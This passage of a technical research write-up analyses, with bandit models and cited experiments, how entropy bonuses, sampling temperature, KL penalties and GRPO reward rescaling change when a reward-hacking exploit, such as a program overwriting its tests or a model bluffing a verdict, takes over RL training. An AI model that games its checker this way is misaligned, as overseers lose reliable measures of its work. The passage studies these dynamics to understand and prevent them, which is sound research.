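which is one half at τ = Δ/ln M. For an answer of 100 tokens with ten options each, ln M is 230, and with Δ = 1 the threshold is τ = 0.0043. At 0.0040 the exploit takes almost all the probability, and at 0.0047 it has almost none. This applies to the entropy of the whole answer. If the software averages entropy over tokens, the threshold is 100 times higher.

In practice, exploits and honest solutions can both be worded in many ways, and the entropy bonus favours whichever has more wordings. If honest solutions have 1,000 times as many equally good forms as the exploit, the bonus gives them an advantage equivalent to 6.9τ in reward. This outweighs a reward gap of 0.2 in the exploit's favour when τ is above 0.029, though a bonus this large might also reward nonsense.

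The comparison with mutation fails most clearly over which variants get help. A mutation changes an existing genome in a few places, so it produces only neighbours of what is already there. The entropy term raises every rare behaviour, however unlike the current ones, and the rarest rise fastest in relative terms. It has no preference for variants close to something that works, so most of what it promotes in a language model is useless text. (A KL penalty, by contrast, favours whatever the reference policy already does.)

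In practice, token-level bonuses are somewhat closer to mutation than the equation suggests, because the software computes entropy only at the prefixes that appear in sampled rollouts. The bonus therefore makes alternative next tokens more likely after text the policy already samples, and it reaches an exploit made of several unlikely tokens one token at a time.

### Entropy in language-model training

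Without intervention, entropy usually falls quickly. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted the relation

R = −a e^H + b,

where R is the score on held-out problems, H is the policy's entropy, and a and b are constants for a given model and dataset. The score can't rise above b − a, which it reaches when entropy is used up. Cui and colleagues trained eleven models without a KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gains. Coefficients fitted to 36 steps predicted the next 200 with an error of about 1%.

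R measures real performance, so the relation may not hold once an exploit raises the training reward without improving that performance. The paper's explanation of why entropy falls still applies. Under policy gradient, entropy changes with the covariance between an action's log-probability and its advantage. Reinforcing an action that is already common lowers entropy, while reinforcing a rare one raises it. The practitioners' guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) claims that raising the probability of winners lowers entropy by definition, but this is wrong when the winners are rare. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces entropy collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages, which fits the covariance explanation if most of those tokens were already common.

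An exploit's takeover should raise entropy before lowering it. In the two-armed bandit, entropy rises from 0.008 nats when the exploit's share is 0.1% to 0.69 nats when its share is 50%, and then falls. A developer would struggle to see this in a training log. If one decision in a 500-token answer determines whether the model cheats, the peak adds only 0.0014 nats to the average entropy per token.

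Cui and colleagues found the usual entropy bonus and reference-KL penalty ineffective. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the vast number of possible tokens and the length of the answers, and restricts its bonus to selected tokens. Cui and colleagues instead limit updates to the small fraction of tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov drops some of these tokens from the update, and KL-Cov penalises changes in the tokens' probabilities. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation of their code, reports that KL-Cov raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average over seven mathematics benchmarks from 45.8 to 52.2, while Clip-Cov raised it to 50.3.

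A rare exploit's tokens have low probability and high advantage, so neither method would hold back its early growth. Once the exploit was common, both methods would restrain its tokens, among others. This would probably lengthen the takeover more than the delay before it.

Asymmetric clipping, or *Clip-Higher*, acts earlier. GRPO normally stops reinforcing a token once its probability has changed by a set proportion, often 20%, since the batch was drawn. With a 20% limit, a token at 50% can reach 60% in one batch, but a token at 0.1% can reach only 0.12%. Clip-Higher raises the upper limit. An exploit that depends on one token needs at least 35 batches to rise from 0.1% to 50% with a 20% limit, and at least 24 with a 30% limit. These minimums are approximate because an update can overshoot the limit. For the 32-billion-parameter model, Clip-Higher raised the average only to 47.2, and the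 score on the MATH-500 benchmark fell from 84.2 to 77.2.

Later results cast doubt on entropy as a target. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several methods and found that the ranking by entropy didn't match the ranking by accuracy. A seven-billion-parameter model trained with one method still solved 71% of MATH-500 problems, even though its entropy fell almost to zero early in training. With Clip-Cov, the accuracy of a model of the same size fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000, as its answers grew to the length limit and no longer included a final result. Nearly every rollout then failed, so most groups had equal rewards and produced no update that could repair the model.

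Experiments on temperature are consistent with the distinction between changing how a model samples and changing its objective. According to *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), earlier work found that a higher sampling temperature delays entropy collapse but doesn't prevent it. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a temperature of 1.2 gave more stable training than a lower one, and high temperatures late in training helped the model keep improving. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) trains the model to choose its own temperature from the task reward. If an exploit also earned that reward, such a model could learn to sample at a high temperature until it found the first step of the exploit, then lower the temperature to carry out the remaining steps reliably.

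### Separating selection from variation

*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes EVOL-RL, which trains on mathematics problems without known solutions. Like the earlier method TTRL, it counts the answer that most rollouts agree on as correct. TTRL tends to narrow the range of answers, which makes a wrong majority hard to overturn. EVOL-RL encourages variety among answers counted as correct and, separately, among those counted as incorrect.

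EVOL-RL gives rollouts with the majority answer a reward between 0.5 and 1, and the others a reward between −1 and −0.5. Within each range, a rollout earns more if its reasoning is unlike that of the other rollouts. A minority answer therefore always earns less than a majority one, however novel its reasoning. The method also uses a token-level entropy bonus and asymmetric clipping.

EVOL-RL's solve rate was 5.3 percentage points higher than TTRL's in one attempt and 11.8 points higher within 16 attempts, averaged over two model sizes, three training sets and five benchmarks. For the smaller model, removing the entropy bonus cut one-attempt accuracy on the AIME25 competition problems from 17.1% to 6.6% after training on the small AIME24 set, but only from 16.1% to 14.7% after training on MATH-500. With AIME24 training, also removing asymmetric clipping raised accuracy from 6.6% to 9.2%, so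 the effects of the two components are not additive.

The same design could be risky with a flawed checker in place of the majority vote. Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts solve a problem in nearly the same way and one overwrites the tests. With ordinary rewards, all 16 earn the same, so the rewards don't change the policy. With the novelty bands, the exploit earns 1 and the others about 0.5, which gives the exploit a scaled advantage of +3.87, as large as that of a lone exploit among 15 failures. Restricting variation to answers that pass selection keeps out nonsense but doesn't keep out exploits, because the flawed checker accepts them.

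### Whether exploration helps the exploit or the honest solution

More exploration speeds up both exploits and the honest solutions that compete with them. Raising the temperature helps the rarer of the two more, which is usually the exploit. In the three-arm example with 10% honest work and 0.1% exploits, the exploit starts out 100 times rarer than honest work at T = 1 but only 35 times rarer at T = 1.3. Under the replicator law, the exploit overtakes honest work after 18 units of time at T = 1.3, instead of 23 at T = 1. Under the softmax law, where competition delays the exploit much more, it overtakes about eight times sooner at T = 1.3 according to the approximate formula.

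The exploit also benefits from being shorter than an honest program, and more so at higher temperatures. If each token has a 99.9% chance of being right at T = 1, a 400-token program has no errors 67% of the time at T = 1 and 14% at T = 1.3. For a 30-token exploit, the rate only drops from 97% to 86%. The reward gap between them therefore grows from 0.30 to 0.72, at least until training makes the policy more certain of the honest program's tokens.

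A higher temperature can help the honest solution on problems where honest success is even rarer than the exploit. If the honest solution has a 0.01% share and the exploit has 0.1%, a temperature of 1.3 cuts the exploit's lead from tenfold to about sixfold. The honest solution also turns up sooner, and if it earns as much as the exploit, it has a better chance of taking over instead. An entropy bonus also helps honest solutions when they take many more forms than the exploit. On most tasks that a model can partly solve, though, the bandit calculations suggest that a higher temperature makes the exploit take over sooner.

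No published experiment appears to have tested this by varying the training temperature and measuring exploit onset. Deng and colleagues varied the learning rate, the number of rollouts and the order of prompts, but list a single temperature for all their runs. *Countdown-Code* varied temperature only when sampling from models that had already learned to hack. One model, trained on examples before reinforcement learning, hacked in 85.0% of answers at T = 1 and 96.3% when it always chose the most likely token. This increase is expected once the exploit is the majority behaviour. The hacking rate of a second model, trained by reinforcement learning alone, hardly changed with temperature. If cheating is a single two-way decision, that model must have been nearly certain on each prompt whether to cheat.

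A direct test would be to train the same starting model at several temperatures, compute gradients at each run's sampling temperature, and count exploits in separate samples drawn at T = 1. For an exploit that depends on one decision with 0.1% probability, the softmax law predicts that t50 is about 26 times longer at T = 0.7 than at T = 1.3. A much smaller ratio would suggest that the exploit can begin in many moderately likely ways, or that its growth depends less on rarity than the softmax law assumes.

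## KL penalties and the reward an exploit needs

A KL penalty pulls the policy towards a reference policy and, unlike temperature, changes where training settles. If the penalty's weight β is large enough, given the exploit's reward gap and starting share, it can keep a rare exploit rare even when the exploit earns the most reward.

### The threshold

Let π_i be arm i's probability under the trained policy, ρ_i its probability under the reference policy, and r_i its reward. Training with the penalty maximises

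J = Σ π_i r_i − β Σ π_i ln(π_i/ρ_i).

To find the maximum, define a second distribution,

π*_i = ρ_i e^(r_i/β) / Z, with Z = Σ ρ_i e^(r_i/β).

Solving this for r_i and substituting it into J gives

J = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence in the second is zero only when π = π*, so the optimum is π*. It is the reference policy multiplied by e^(r/β) and renormalised, which is called an *exponential tilt*.

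With two arms, the tilt multiplies the exploit's odds by e^(Δ/β). If training starts from the reference policy, the exploit's log-odds end at

z* = z0 + Δ/β,

and the exploit has more than half the probability exactly when

Δ > β ln((1 − q0)/q0).

With Δ = 1, the critical β is 0.145 for an exploit that starts at 0.1% and 0.072 for one that starts at one in a million. Making an exploit a thousand times rarer therefore halves the penalty needed to keep it in the minority. The critical β is proportional to the reward scale. In the LeetCode task with overwritable tests, the reward gap is 3 on problems the model never solves, so the critical β is 0.43 for an exploit that starts at 0.09%.

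*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range of β. At β = 0.001, a reward gap of 1 adds 1,000 to the exploit's log-odds. An exploit that starts at 0.1% needs an increase of only 6.9 to reach one half, so a gap of 0.007 would be enough. The penalty is this weak because a policy that always exploits has a divergence of ln(1/q0), or 6.9 nats, and at β = 0.001 the penalty subtracts only 0.0069 from its reward.

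### The delay

Differentiating the KL divergence with respect to z gives q(1 − q)(z − z0). Under a natural gradient, which produces the replicator equation when there is no penalty, the factor q(1 − q) cancels and

dz/dt = η(Δ − β(z − z0)).

The solution is z(t) = z0 + (Δ/β)(1 − e^(−ηβt)). Let x be β divided by its critical value. Setting z = 0 and dividing by the onset time without a penalty gives the delay factor

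−ln(1 − x)/x.

The table uses Δ = 1 and a starting share of 0.1%.

| β | x | Onset time, relative to no penalty | Takeover width, relative to no penalty | Final exploit share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 1.00 | 1.01 | almost 100% |
| 0.014 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.11 | almost 100% |
| 0.072 | 0.5 | 1.39 | 2.07 | 99.9% |
| 0.101 | 0.7 | 1.72 | 4.3 | 95% |
| 0.130 | 0.9 | 2.56 | never reaches 90% | 68% |
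| 0.145 | 1 | infinite | never reaches 90% | 50% |

The KL penalty delays the takeover very little unless the penalty is nearly strong enough to prevent it. The penalty affects the takeover's width more, because it pulls the policy back harder as the policy moves away from the reference.

Under ordinary gradient ascent the factor q(1 − q) stays, and

dz/dt = ηq(1 − q)(Δ − β(z − z0)).

The end point is the same, but the delay factor falls to 1.09 at x = 0.5 and 1.21 at x = 0.9. For most of the onset time, the exploit's share stays close to its starting value, so the policy has hardly moved and the penalty is almost zero.

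### Honest solutions under the same penalty

The tilt depends only on an answer's reward and its probability under the reference policy, so it treats a rare correct solution like a rare exploit. If a model solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts and earns nothing otherwise, a β of 0.145 also limits the correct solution to half of the answers. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a method for finding rare solutions, argues that the KL penalty stabilizes training but gives too little weight to valid answers that are unlikely under the reference policy.

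A penalty works better when honest work starts out much more common and the exploit's lead over it is small. In the three-arm example with rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, where 10% of answers start as honest work and 0.1% as exploits, the tilt gives these final shares:

| β | Failure | Honest work | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 38% | 61% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 93% | 7% |
| 0.05 | near 0 | 65% | 35% |
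| 0.04 | near 0 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.02 | near 0 | 0.5% | 99.5% |

The exploit overtakes honest work when β is below 0.2/ln(100), or about 0.043. At β = 0.1, the model still learns honest work, and the exploit is held to 7%. The upper end of the typical range therefore gives some protection here, but none against an exploit that competes only with failure. At β = 0.02, the exploit still takes over, but under the replicator law it does so after 31 units of time instead of 23.

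The KL penalty also keeps honest work rare on harder problems. If honest work starts at one in 100,000 answers and there is no exploit, a β of 0.1 limits honest work to about 3% of answers.

### KL-regularised training as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the tilt as a Bayesian posterior in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference policy is the prior, and e^(r/β) is the likelihood. Training minimises the policy's divergence from the posterior, which is a form of variational inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for whole trajectories.

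An exploit with a prior probability of 0.1% has prior odds of 1 to 999. With Δ = 1 and β = 0.1, the reward counts as evidence with a Bayes factor of e^(Δ/β) = e^10, or about 22,000, so the posterior odds are about 22 to 1 in the exploit's favour. A smaller β makes the checker's verdict count as stronger evidence.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure, a reward that specifies the wrong posterior and training that approximates the right posterior badly. A flawed checker is a failure of the first kind, so better optimisation brings the policy closer to the exploit.

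The equivalence assumes that the policy can represent the posterior, and Korbak and colleagues note that a language model may be unable to. This limit can change which behaviour dominates. Suppose 10% of the reference model's programs are correct, 0.1% overwrite the tests, and both kinds earn a reward of 3.5. The posterior weights each program by its own reward, so correct programs remain 100 times as common as exploits, and the exploit ends at about 1%. The two-armed bandit instead treats all honest programs as one arm with a fixed success rate of about 10%. The reward gap between the arms is then 2.7, and the exploit dominates whenever β is below about 0.39. A real model is somewhere in between, depending on how well it can learn to write correct programs without also writing more failed ones.

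*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts qualitatively that a policy can collapse when β is small and the model can't reach the ideal distribution, because a slightly higher pass rate then outweighs a large loss of variety. Suppose one reachable policy passes the checker 90% of the time with a divergence of 2 nats from the reference, and another passes 95% of the time with a divergence of 30 nats. The second policy scores higher on the training objective if 0.05 is greater than 28β, that is, if β is below about 0.0018.

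Even a model that reaches the optimum exactly can put most of its probability on a few answers. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that common settings, such as weak regularisation and equal rewards for all correct answers, specify this kind of concentrated optimum. At β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies an answer's odds by about 22,000. If two answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference policy, so a rare correct answer remains rare relative to a common one. This argument concerns the optimum, so it provides little information about a run that stops far from it.

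According to GX-Chen and colleagues, neither KL direction avoids the problem. Their remedy, MARA, changes the target so that it has several modes. If the checker accepts an exploit, that target might include the exploit too.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised optimum gives every action some probability if the reference policy does, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. The proof is correct, but an exploit can still take over because the guaranteed probability of honest work can be extremely small. With Δ = 1, β = 0.001 and an exploit that starts at 0.1%, honest work ends at a probability of about 10⁻⁴³¹.

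*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to the expected-reward objective. A KL penalty opposes that pressure but doesn't remove it. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability, so that final probabilities are proportional to rewards. If honest work gets a reward of 0.8 and an exploit gets 1, their final probabilities would be 44% and 56%, however rare the exploit was at first.

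### Rewards with heavy tails

The threshold assumes a known, finite reward gap. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines learned reward models, whose errors might have no practical upper limit. It treats the reward as true utility plus an error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, Z is infinite for every β, so the exponential tilt does not exist.

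Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies then have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence. Such a policy almost always behaves like the reference model but very occasionally gives an answer with an enormous reward. If a policy gives a rare answer with frequency α, and the reference model gives it with frequency ρ, the divergence is about α ln(α/ρ).

Suppose the policy gains 10 in average reward by giving an answer with reward t a fraction 10/t of the time. The table compares a heavy tail, where the probability of a reward of at least t is 1/t², with a light tail, where it is e^(−t).

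| Reward of the rare answer | Frequency in the policy | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.09 nats | 10 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0002 nats | 10 nats |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero while the gain in reward stays the same, so the penalty eventually falls below the gain however large β is. If the high reward comes from error rather than utility, the policy can be barely more useful than the reference model.

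A pass-or-fail checker can't produce this result, because its rewards are bounded. Kwa and colleagues also prove that, with light tails, true utility grows without limit as β approaches zero, but their proof requires the utility to be unbounded and the error to be independent of it. Neither condition holds for tests that the program can overwrite, where the reward is wrong precisely when the program avoids the task. Neither theorem therefore covers the usual coding exploit, so the finite threshold remains the relevant one.

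Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, though one plot was ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. Using the best sequence in 1% of answers would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This would improve the penalised objective only if β were below about 0.002. A policy could gain far more reward for the same divergence by favouring better ordinary answers.

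### When GRPO rescales the rewards

GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the reward gap that the penalty has to offset. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the consequences for rewards of 0 and 1. In each round, the software computes advantages from the old policy and then finds the best policy under the KL penalty. If only exploits earn reward, the exploit's log-odds after round n are

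z_n = z0 + 1 / (β √(q(1 − q) + ε)),

where q is the exploit's share after the previous round and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Mroueh proves that the fixed points of this equation always lie above the starting share. He presents this as evidence that GRPO amplifies success, but it applies equally to an exploit that the checker counts as a success.

The derivation leaves out clipping and assumes that each round finds the exact optimum among all possible policies, so it overstates how much the exploit grows in the first round. With a starting share of 0.1% and ε = 0.00001, the first round adds 31/β to the log-odds, so the exploit's share would stay below one half only if β were above 4.6.

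Training usually takes a small step and then draws new rollouts, so the standard deviation at the crossing point determines the critical β. At q = 50% the standard deviation is 0.5. Dividing by it doubles a reward gap of 1, which raises the critical β from 0.145 to 0.29. Even with a β of 1, the exploit grows to 6%, compared with 0.27% without this rescaling. These figures assume very large groups, but the critical β is still about 0.28 with groups of 16.

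The rescaling has a larger effect when honest work earns a steady 0.8 and the exploit earns 1. Once failures have disappeared, the division makes a lead of 0.2 count as much as a lead of 1, and the β needed to keep the exploit below honest work in the three-arm example rises from 0.043 to 0.43. This largely eliminates the range of β that suppressed the exploit while allowing honest work to spread.

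Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, build on Mroueh's fixed point. They approximate training near it as a damped spring with stiffness proportional to β, so a small β pulls training only weakly towards the fixed point. They also predict that group size affects the noise but not the average path, and their training curves on mathematics problems roughly agree. This doesn't contradict the earlier calculation that larger groups speed up a rare exploit, because the approximation applies close to the fixed point.

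### Estimators, resets and early stopping

Training software can't add up the divergence over every possible answer, so it estimates it from sampled tokens. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares two common estimators. With u as the token's reference probability divided by its current probability, they are

k1 = −ln u and k3 = u − 1 − ln u.

Both have the correct average when the samples come from the current policy, and many programs favour k3 because it is never negative. But an estimator with the correct average value need not have the correct average gradient. If the software adds k1 to the loss and differentiates it directly, the average gradient is zero and there is effectively no penalty. With k3, which GRPO as introduced in *DeepSeekMath* uses in this way, the two-armed bandit gives an average pull on z of

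β(q − q0) instead of βq(1 − q)(z − z0).

The new expression is the gradient of the divergence in the opposite direction, which averages over the reference policy's answers. For an exploit that started at 0.1%, it is about 3.5 times weaker when the share reaches one half. With Δ = 1, the exploit's share now ends at about 1 − β, so holding it below one half requires a β of 0.5 rather than 0.145. Subtracting k1 from the reward, as Che and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

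Replacing the reference policy during training also raises the limit. With β = 0.29, twice the critical value for Δ = 1, training to convergence raises the exploit from 0.1% to 3%. If developers then make the trained model the new reference, the next stage raises the exploit to 50%, and another raises it to 97%. After n stages, the policy is proportional to the original reference times e^(nr/β), so the effective penalty is β/n.

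Most runs also stop before they reach the optimum. Under the replicator law, the penalty takes a time of about 1/(ηβ) to have a noticeable effect, which is 1,000/η for β = 0.001, but the exploit takes over after 6.9/η. If a run ends before then, the exploit is rare because training stopped in time, not because of the penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly reports that, in training on human feedback, explicit penalties often add little compared with stopping at a chosen divergence. The penalties produced more proxy reward for the same divergence, but no more true reward.

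The evidence on verifiable rewards supports the same conclusion but is less detailed. Mroueh cites Lambert and colleagues (2024), who found reward hacking on verifiable constraints when the KL penalty was weak. This is consistent with a threshold but doesn't test the predicted delay. For an exploit with Δ = 1 that starts at 0.1%, raising β from 0.001 to 0.014 should delay onset by only about 5%, and normal variation between runs could easily hide that. An experiment to test the delay would need values of β close to the threshold, where both the delay and the exploit's final share change quickly.

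### A penalty with almost no pull

Che and colleagues studied a case where the KL penalty failed to restore a behaviour that training had made rare. They trained models to answer factual questions or abstain, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With λ = 4.5, answering has a higher average reward than abstaining if the model is right more than 82% of the time. Abstaining is allowed by design, so it isn't an exploit, but a model that abstains on questions it can answer has learned the wrong policy.

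If z is the log-odds of answering and m the average reward for answering, the policy changes at a rate proportional to

q(1 − q)(m − β(z − z0)).

The forces from the reward and the penalty share the factor q(1 − q), so both vanish as answering becomes rare. If each question had its own logit, the model would still settle close to the correct policy. Che and colleagues show that the collapse also requires that questions share parameters, so that losses on hard questions discourage answering easy ones, and that answering everything loses reward on average.

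Three runs trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of questions, 80% of them hard for the model and 20% easy. In every run, the median probability of answering, measured on 500 separate easy questions, fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right at least 94% of the time. In control runs that removed the hard questions' reward signal but kept their KL penalty, the median stayed at 1.000. By the end of the main runs, the reward gradient was zero and the KL penalty's gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

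A single run with a seven-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. The probability stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, then recovered on many of the questions. Collapse is not always permanent, but it can last for most of a training run.

The paper doesn't give the value of β in the language-model runs, so evidence on the penalty's strength comes from its simulations. In these, raising β a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.01, made average reward recover to zero only 26% sooner. Che and colleagues calculated that always abstaining beats the starting policy when β is below a threshold, which is between 0.041 and 0.139 depending on how often the model answers at first. Most typical values of β are below that threshold.

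The same vanishing factor would make a KL penalty slow to reverse an exploit's takeover. Suppose an exploit has risen from 0.1% to 99.9%, and developers then repair the checker so that neither behaviour has a reward advantage. With β = 0.001 and ordinary gradient ascent, the penalty alone would take about 80,000/η steps to bring the exploit back to 50%, compared with about 1,000/η for the takeover. Differentiating k3 directly gives less protection against a takeover, but its pull doesn't vanish when the exploit is common, so it would reverse this one about ten times faster, in about 8,000/η steps.

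## What the simple models leave out

In the bandit models, each behaviour has its own logit and a fixed reward, and each update is a plain gradient step on fresh samples. In a language model, prompts share parameters, the reward for a behaviour changes as the model gets better or worse at it during training, and the optimizer alters the size and timing of every step.

### Prompts that share parameters

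Let z_i be the exploit's log-odds on prompt i, and ∇z_i the direction in parameter space that raises z_i fastest. Suppose the first words of an answer settle whether it will be an exploit. The rollouts for prompt i then move the parameters along ∇z_i by an amount P_i, the total advantage of the exploits in that group. *Honesty Is a Race* shows that, without division by the standard deviation, P_i has an average of

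(G − 1) q_i(1 − q_i) Δ_i,

and that one step changes the log-odds on any prompt j by approximately

η Σ_i P_i ⟨∇z_i, ∇z_j⟩.

The inner product ⟨∇z_i, ∇z_j⟩ measures how far an update on prompt i moves the exploit's log-odds on prompt j. If it is zero for every pair of different prompts, each prompt is a separate bandit.

Even weak coupling between prompts matters in a large training set. With 1,000 prompts, a prompt's own rollouts supply a thousandth of the average update. If the inner product between two different prompts is 1% of a prompt's inner product with itself, and all prompts push equally, the other 999 together move a prompt's log-odds about ten times as far as its own rollouts do. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) analyses a related effect in training without labels, where the majority answer counts as correct. Each problem's own change slows as the number of problems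 grows, but the change along a shared direction does not, so training collapses only when it uses many problems.

A rare exploit can therefore spread to prompts where training has never sampled it. Suppose the exploit's share is 10% on ten of the 1,000 prompts and 0.001% on the rest, with the same reward gap everywhere. With the 1% coupling, a prompt in the second group gets about 900 times as much push toward the exploit from other prompts as from its own rollouts. Coupling can also work against an exploit, because inner products can be negative. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes how one shared update can raise success on some prompts and lower it on others.

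Differences between prompts also make the takeover more gradual, because the exploit's share passes one half at different times on different prompts. Suppose all prompts move together under the softmax law, but their starting log-odds vary with a standard deviation of 3. If the average starting share is 0.1%, numerical integration gives an onset time of about 1,600 and a takeover width of about 105, in units of 1/(ηΔ), compared with 1,013 and 27 for identical prompts. The width rises from 3% of the onset time to 7%.

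The one-step formula treats the inner products as fixed, which is doubtful over a whole takeover. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. The similarity between the main directions of accumulated parameter change at steps 20 and 80 was about 0.8 in a clean run and roughly 0.2 lower in a run that hacked. Ordinary training reached a proxy reward near 0.9 within about 50 steps, so the change of direction may be as much a result of hacking as a cause.

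In a further test, the gradients were restricted to a few directions taken from a short phase of clean supervised training. With five or ten directions, the model had not started hacking by step 200. With one direction, it did not reach the hacking level within 400 steps. No run was restricted to random directions, so part of the delay may come simply from discarding most of each gradient.

### A bluff against an honest attempt

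*Honesty Is a Race*, by Nathaniel Bottman and Alexei Oblomkov, tests how well the bandit's reward comparison holds when prompts share parameters. In the main task, the model reads facts, rules and a goal in the logic language Datalog and decides whether the goal follows. An answer of "underivable" earns r if the model also lists everything that does follow and a checker accepts the list, and otherwise earns nothing. An answer of "derivable" without a valid proof always earns b, and is a bluff when the goal doesn't follow.

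A second task asks whether a Python function is correct. The answer "buggy" earns r if it comes with a working counterexample, while "correct" always earns b, without any check. In a third task, on school mathematics, "I don't know" always earns b, and a numerical answer earns r if it is right.

If honest attempts succeed with probability p, the bandit predicts that honesty survives when pr/b is above 1. But the bluff's verdict is the right answer on other prompts. Training on correct programs reinforces "correct", and shared parameters carry some of that change over to buggy programs. To first order, a step makes the model more honest exactly when

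p̃r/b > 1 + κ, with κ = s W_o c / (W_t b).

Let q be the probability that the model gives the bluff's verdict on a prompt. W_t is the sum of q(1 − q) over the prompts where the bluff is false, and W_o is the same sum over the prompts where the bluff's verdict is right. On the prompts in W_o, the reward for the right verdict is c higher than for the wrong one. The coupling s compares the average inner product between the two sets of prompts with the average within the first set. The success rate p̃ weights each prompt by q(1 − q), so prompts on which the model always gives the same verdict have zero weight.

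For the Qwen code model before training, s was 0.89, W_o/W_t was 1.04 and c equalled b, so κ was 0.92. At that value, the average reward for an honest attempt must be nearly twice that for the bluff before training favours the honest attempt. As the model settles on the right verdict for correct programs, W_o shrinks, κ falls and the bandit model's comparison applies again.

Bottman and Oblomkov trained models under seven conditions, using GRPO without division by the standard deviation. A run survived if, at the end, the model gave the honest verdict on at least 60% of the relevant test prompts, and collapsed if it did so on at most 20%. "Sharpened" models had first trained with a reward only for valid proofs and lists. The last two columns give the values of pr/b closest to the threshold, with p measured before this training.

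| Condition | p | All runs collapsed at | All runs survived at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, sharpened | 0.77 | no collapse seen | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Mathematics with abstention | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

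No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse. This is a strong result for a two-armed bandit with no fitted constants, although most entries in the table come from only one or two runs, and the code results give only a rough estimate of the threshold.

The bandit model did not predict that some runs would survive at a ratio below 1. They survived because honest attempts improved. To show this, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random with probability p, so improvement did not increase the reward. In nine matched pairs below the threshold, five runs with the checker survived, two collapsed and two ended in between, while all nine lottery runs collapsed. At a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with the checker fell to between 6% and 48% honest, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. Their success rate on new problems rose from 0.77 to about 0.87,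 which brought the current ratio above 1. Below the threshold, the outcome therefore depends on whether honest attempts improve before they become too rare for the model to practise.

#### The early dip and the cost of overpaying

Just above the threshold, honesty fell before it rose, as κ predicts. On the easier Datalog task, runs at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25 dropped from 99% honest to between 84% and 94%, then recovered. The dip was far deeper on code, where the Qwen model at a ratio of 1.25 stopped calling buggy programs buggy and had recovered to only 39% by step 100. When Bottman and Oblomkov removed the correct programs from training, the model called 92% of buggy programs buggy at step 10, compared with 26% in the ordinary run, but by step 30 it called every correct program buggy too.

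Because of the same spillover, rewarding honesty too strongly can do harm. In a bandit, raising r can only help, but with shared parameters, a strong push towards "buggy" on buggy programs also makes the model more likely to call correct programs buggy. The measured couplings imply that this harm begins at a ratio of about 2.2. At a ratio of 2, both code models still recognised correct programs about as often at step 100 as before training. At 3, the Qwen model's rate fell from 80% to 45% and the Phi model's from 74% to 52%. Each model had one run at each ratio, so the results are consistent with a limit of 2.2 but don't locate it precisely.

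GRPO's division by the standard deviation could move the threshold. If r is slightly above b and every attempt in a group succeeds, the rewards differ only by r − b, and dividing by their small standard deviation turns this difference into a large push towards honesty. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated from success rates on individual Datalog problems that the push would change sign at r = b, or pr/b = 0.77, but they did not train with the division. If the calculation is right, the arm with the higher average reward does not always win under standard GRPO.

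### Exploits that change form

Wu and Tang observed test rewriting that was frequent, then rarer, then frequent again. A two-armed bandit with a fixed reward gap Δ can't produce this pattern, because the exploit's log-odds always move in the direction of Δ. The exploit's share can't reverse direction unless Δ changes sign.

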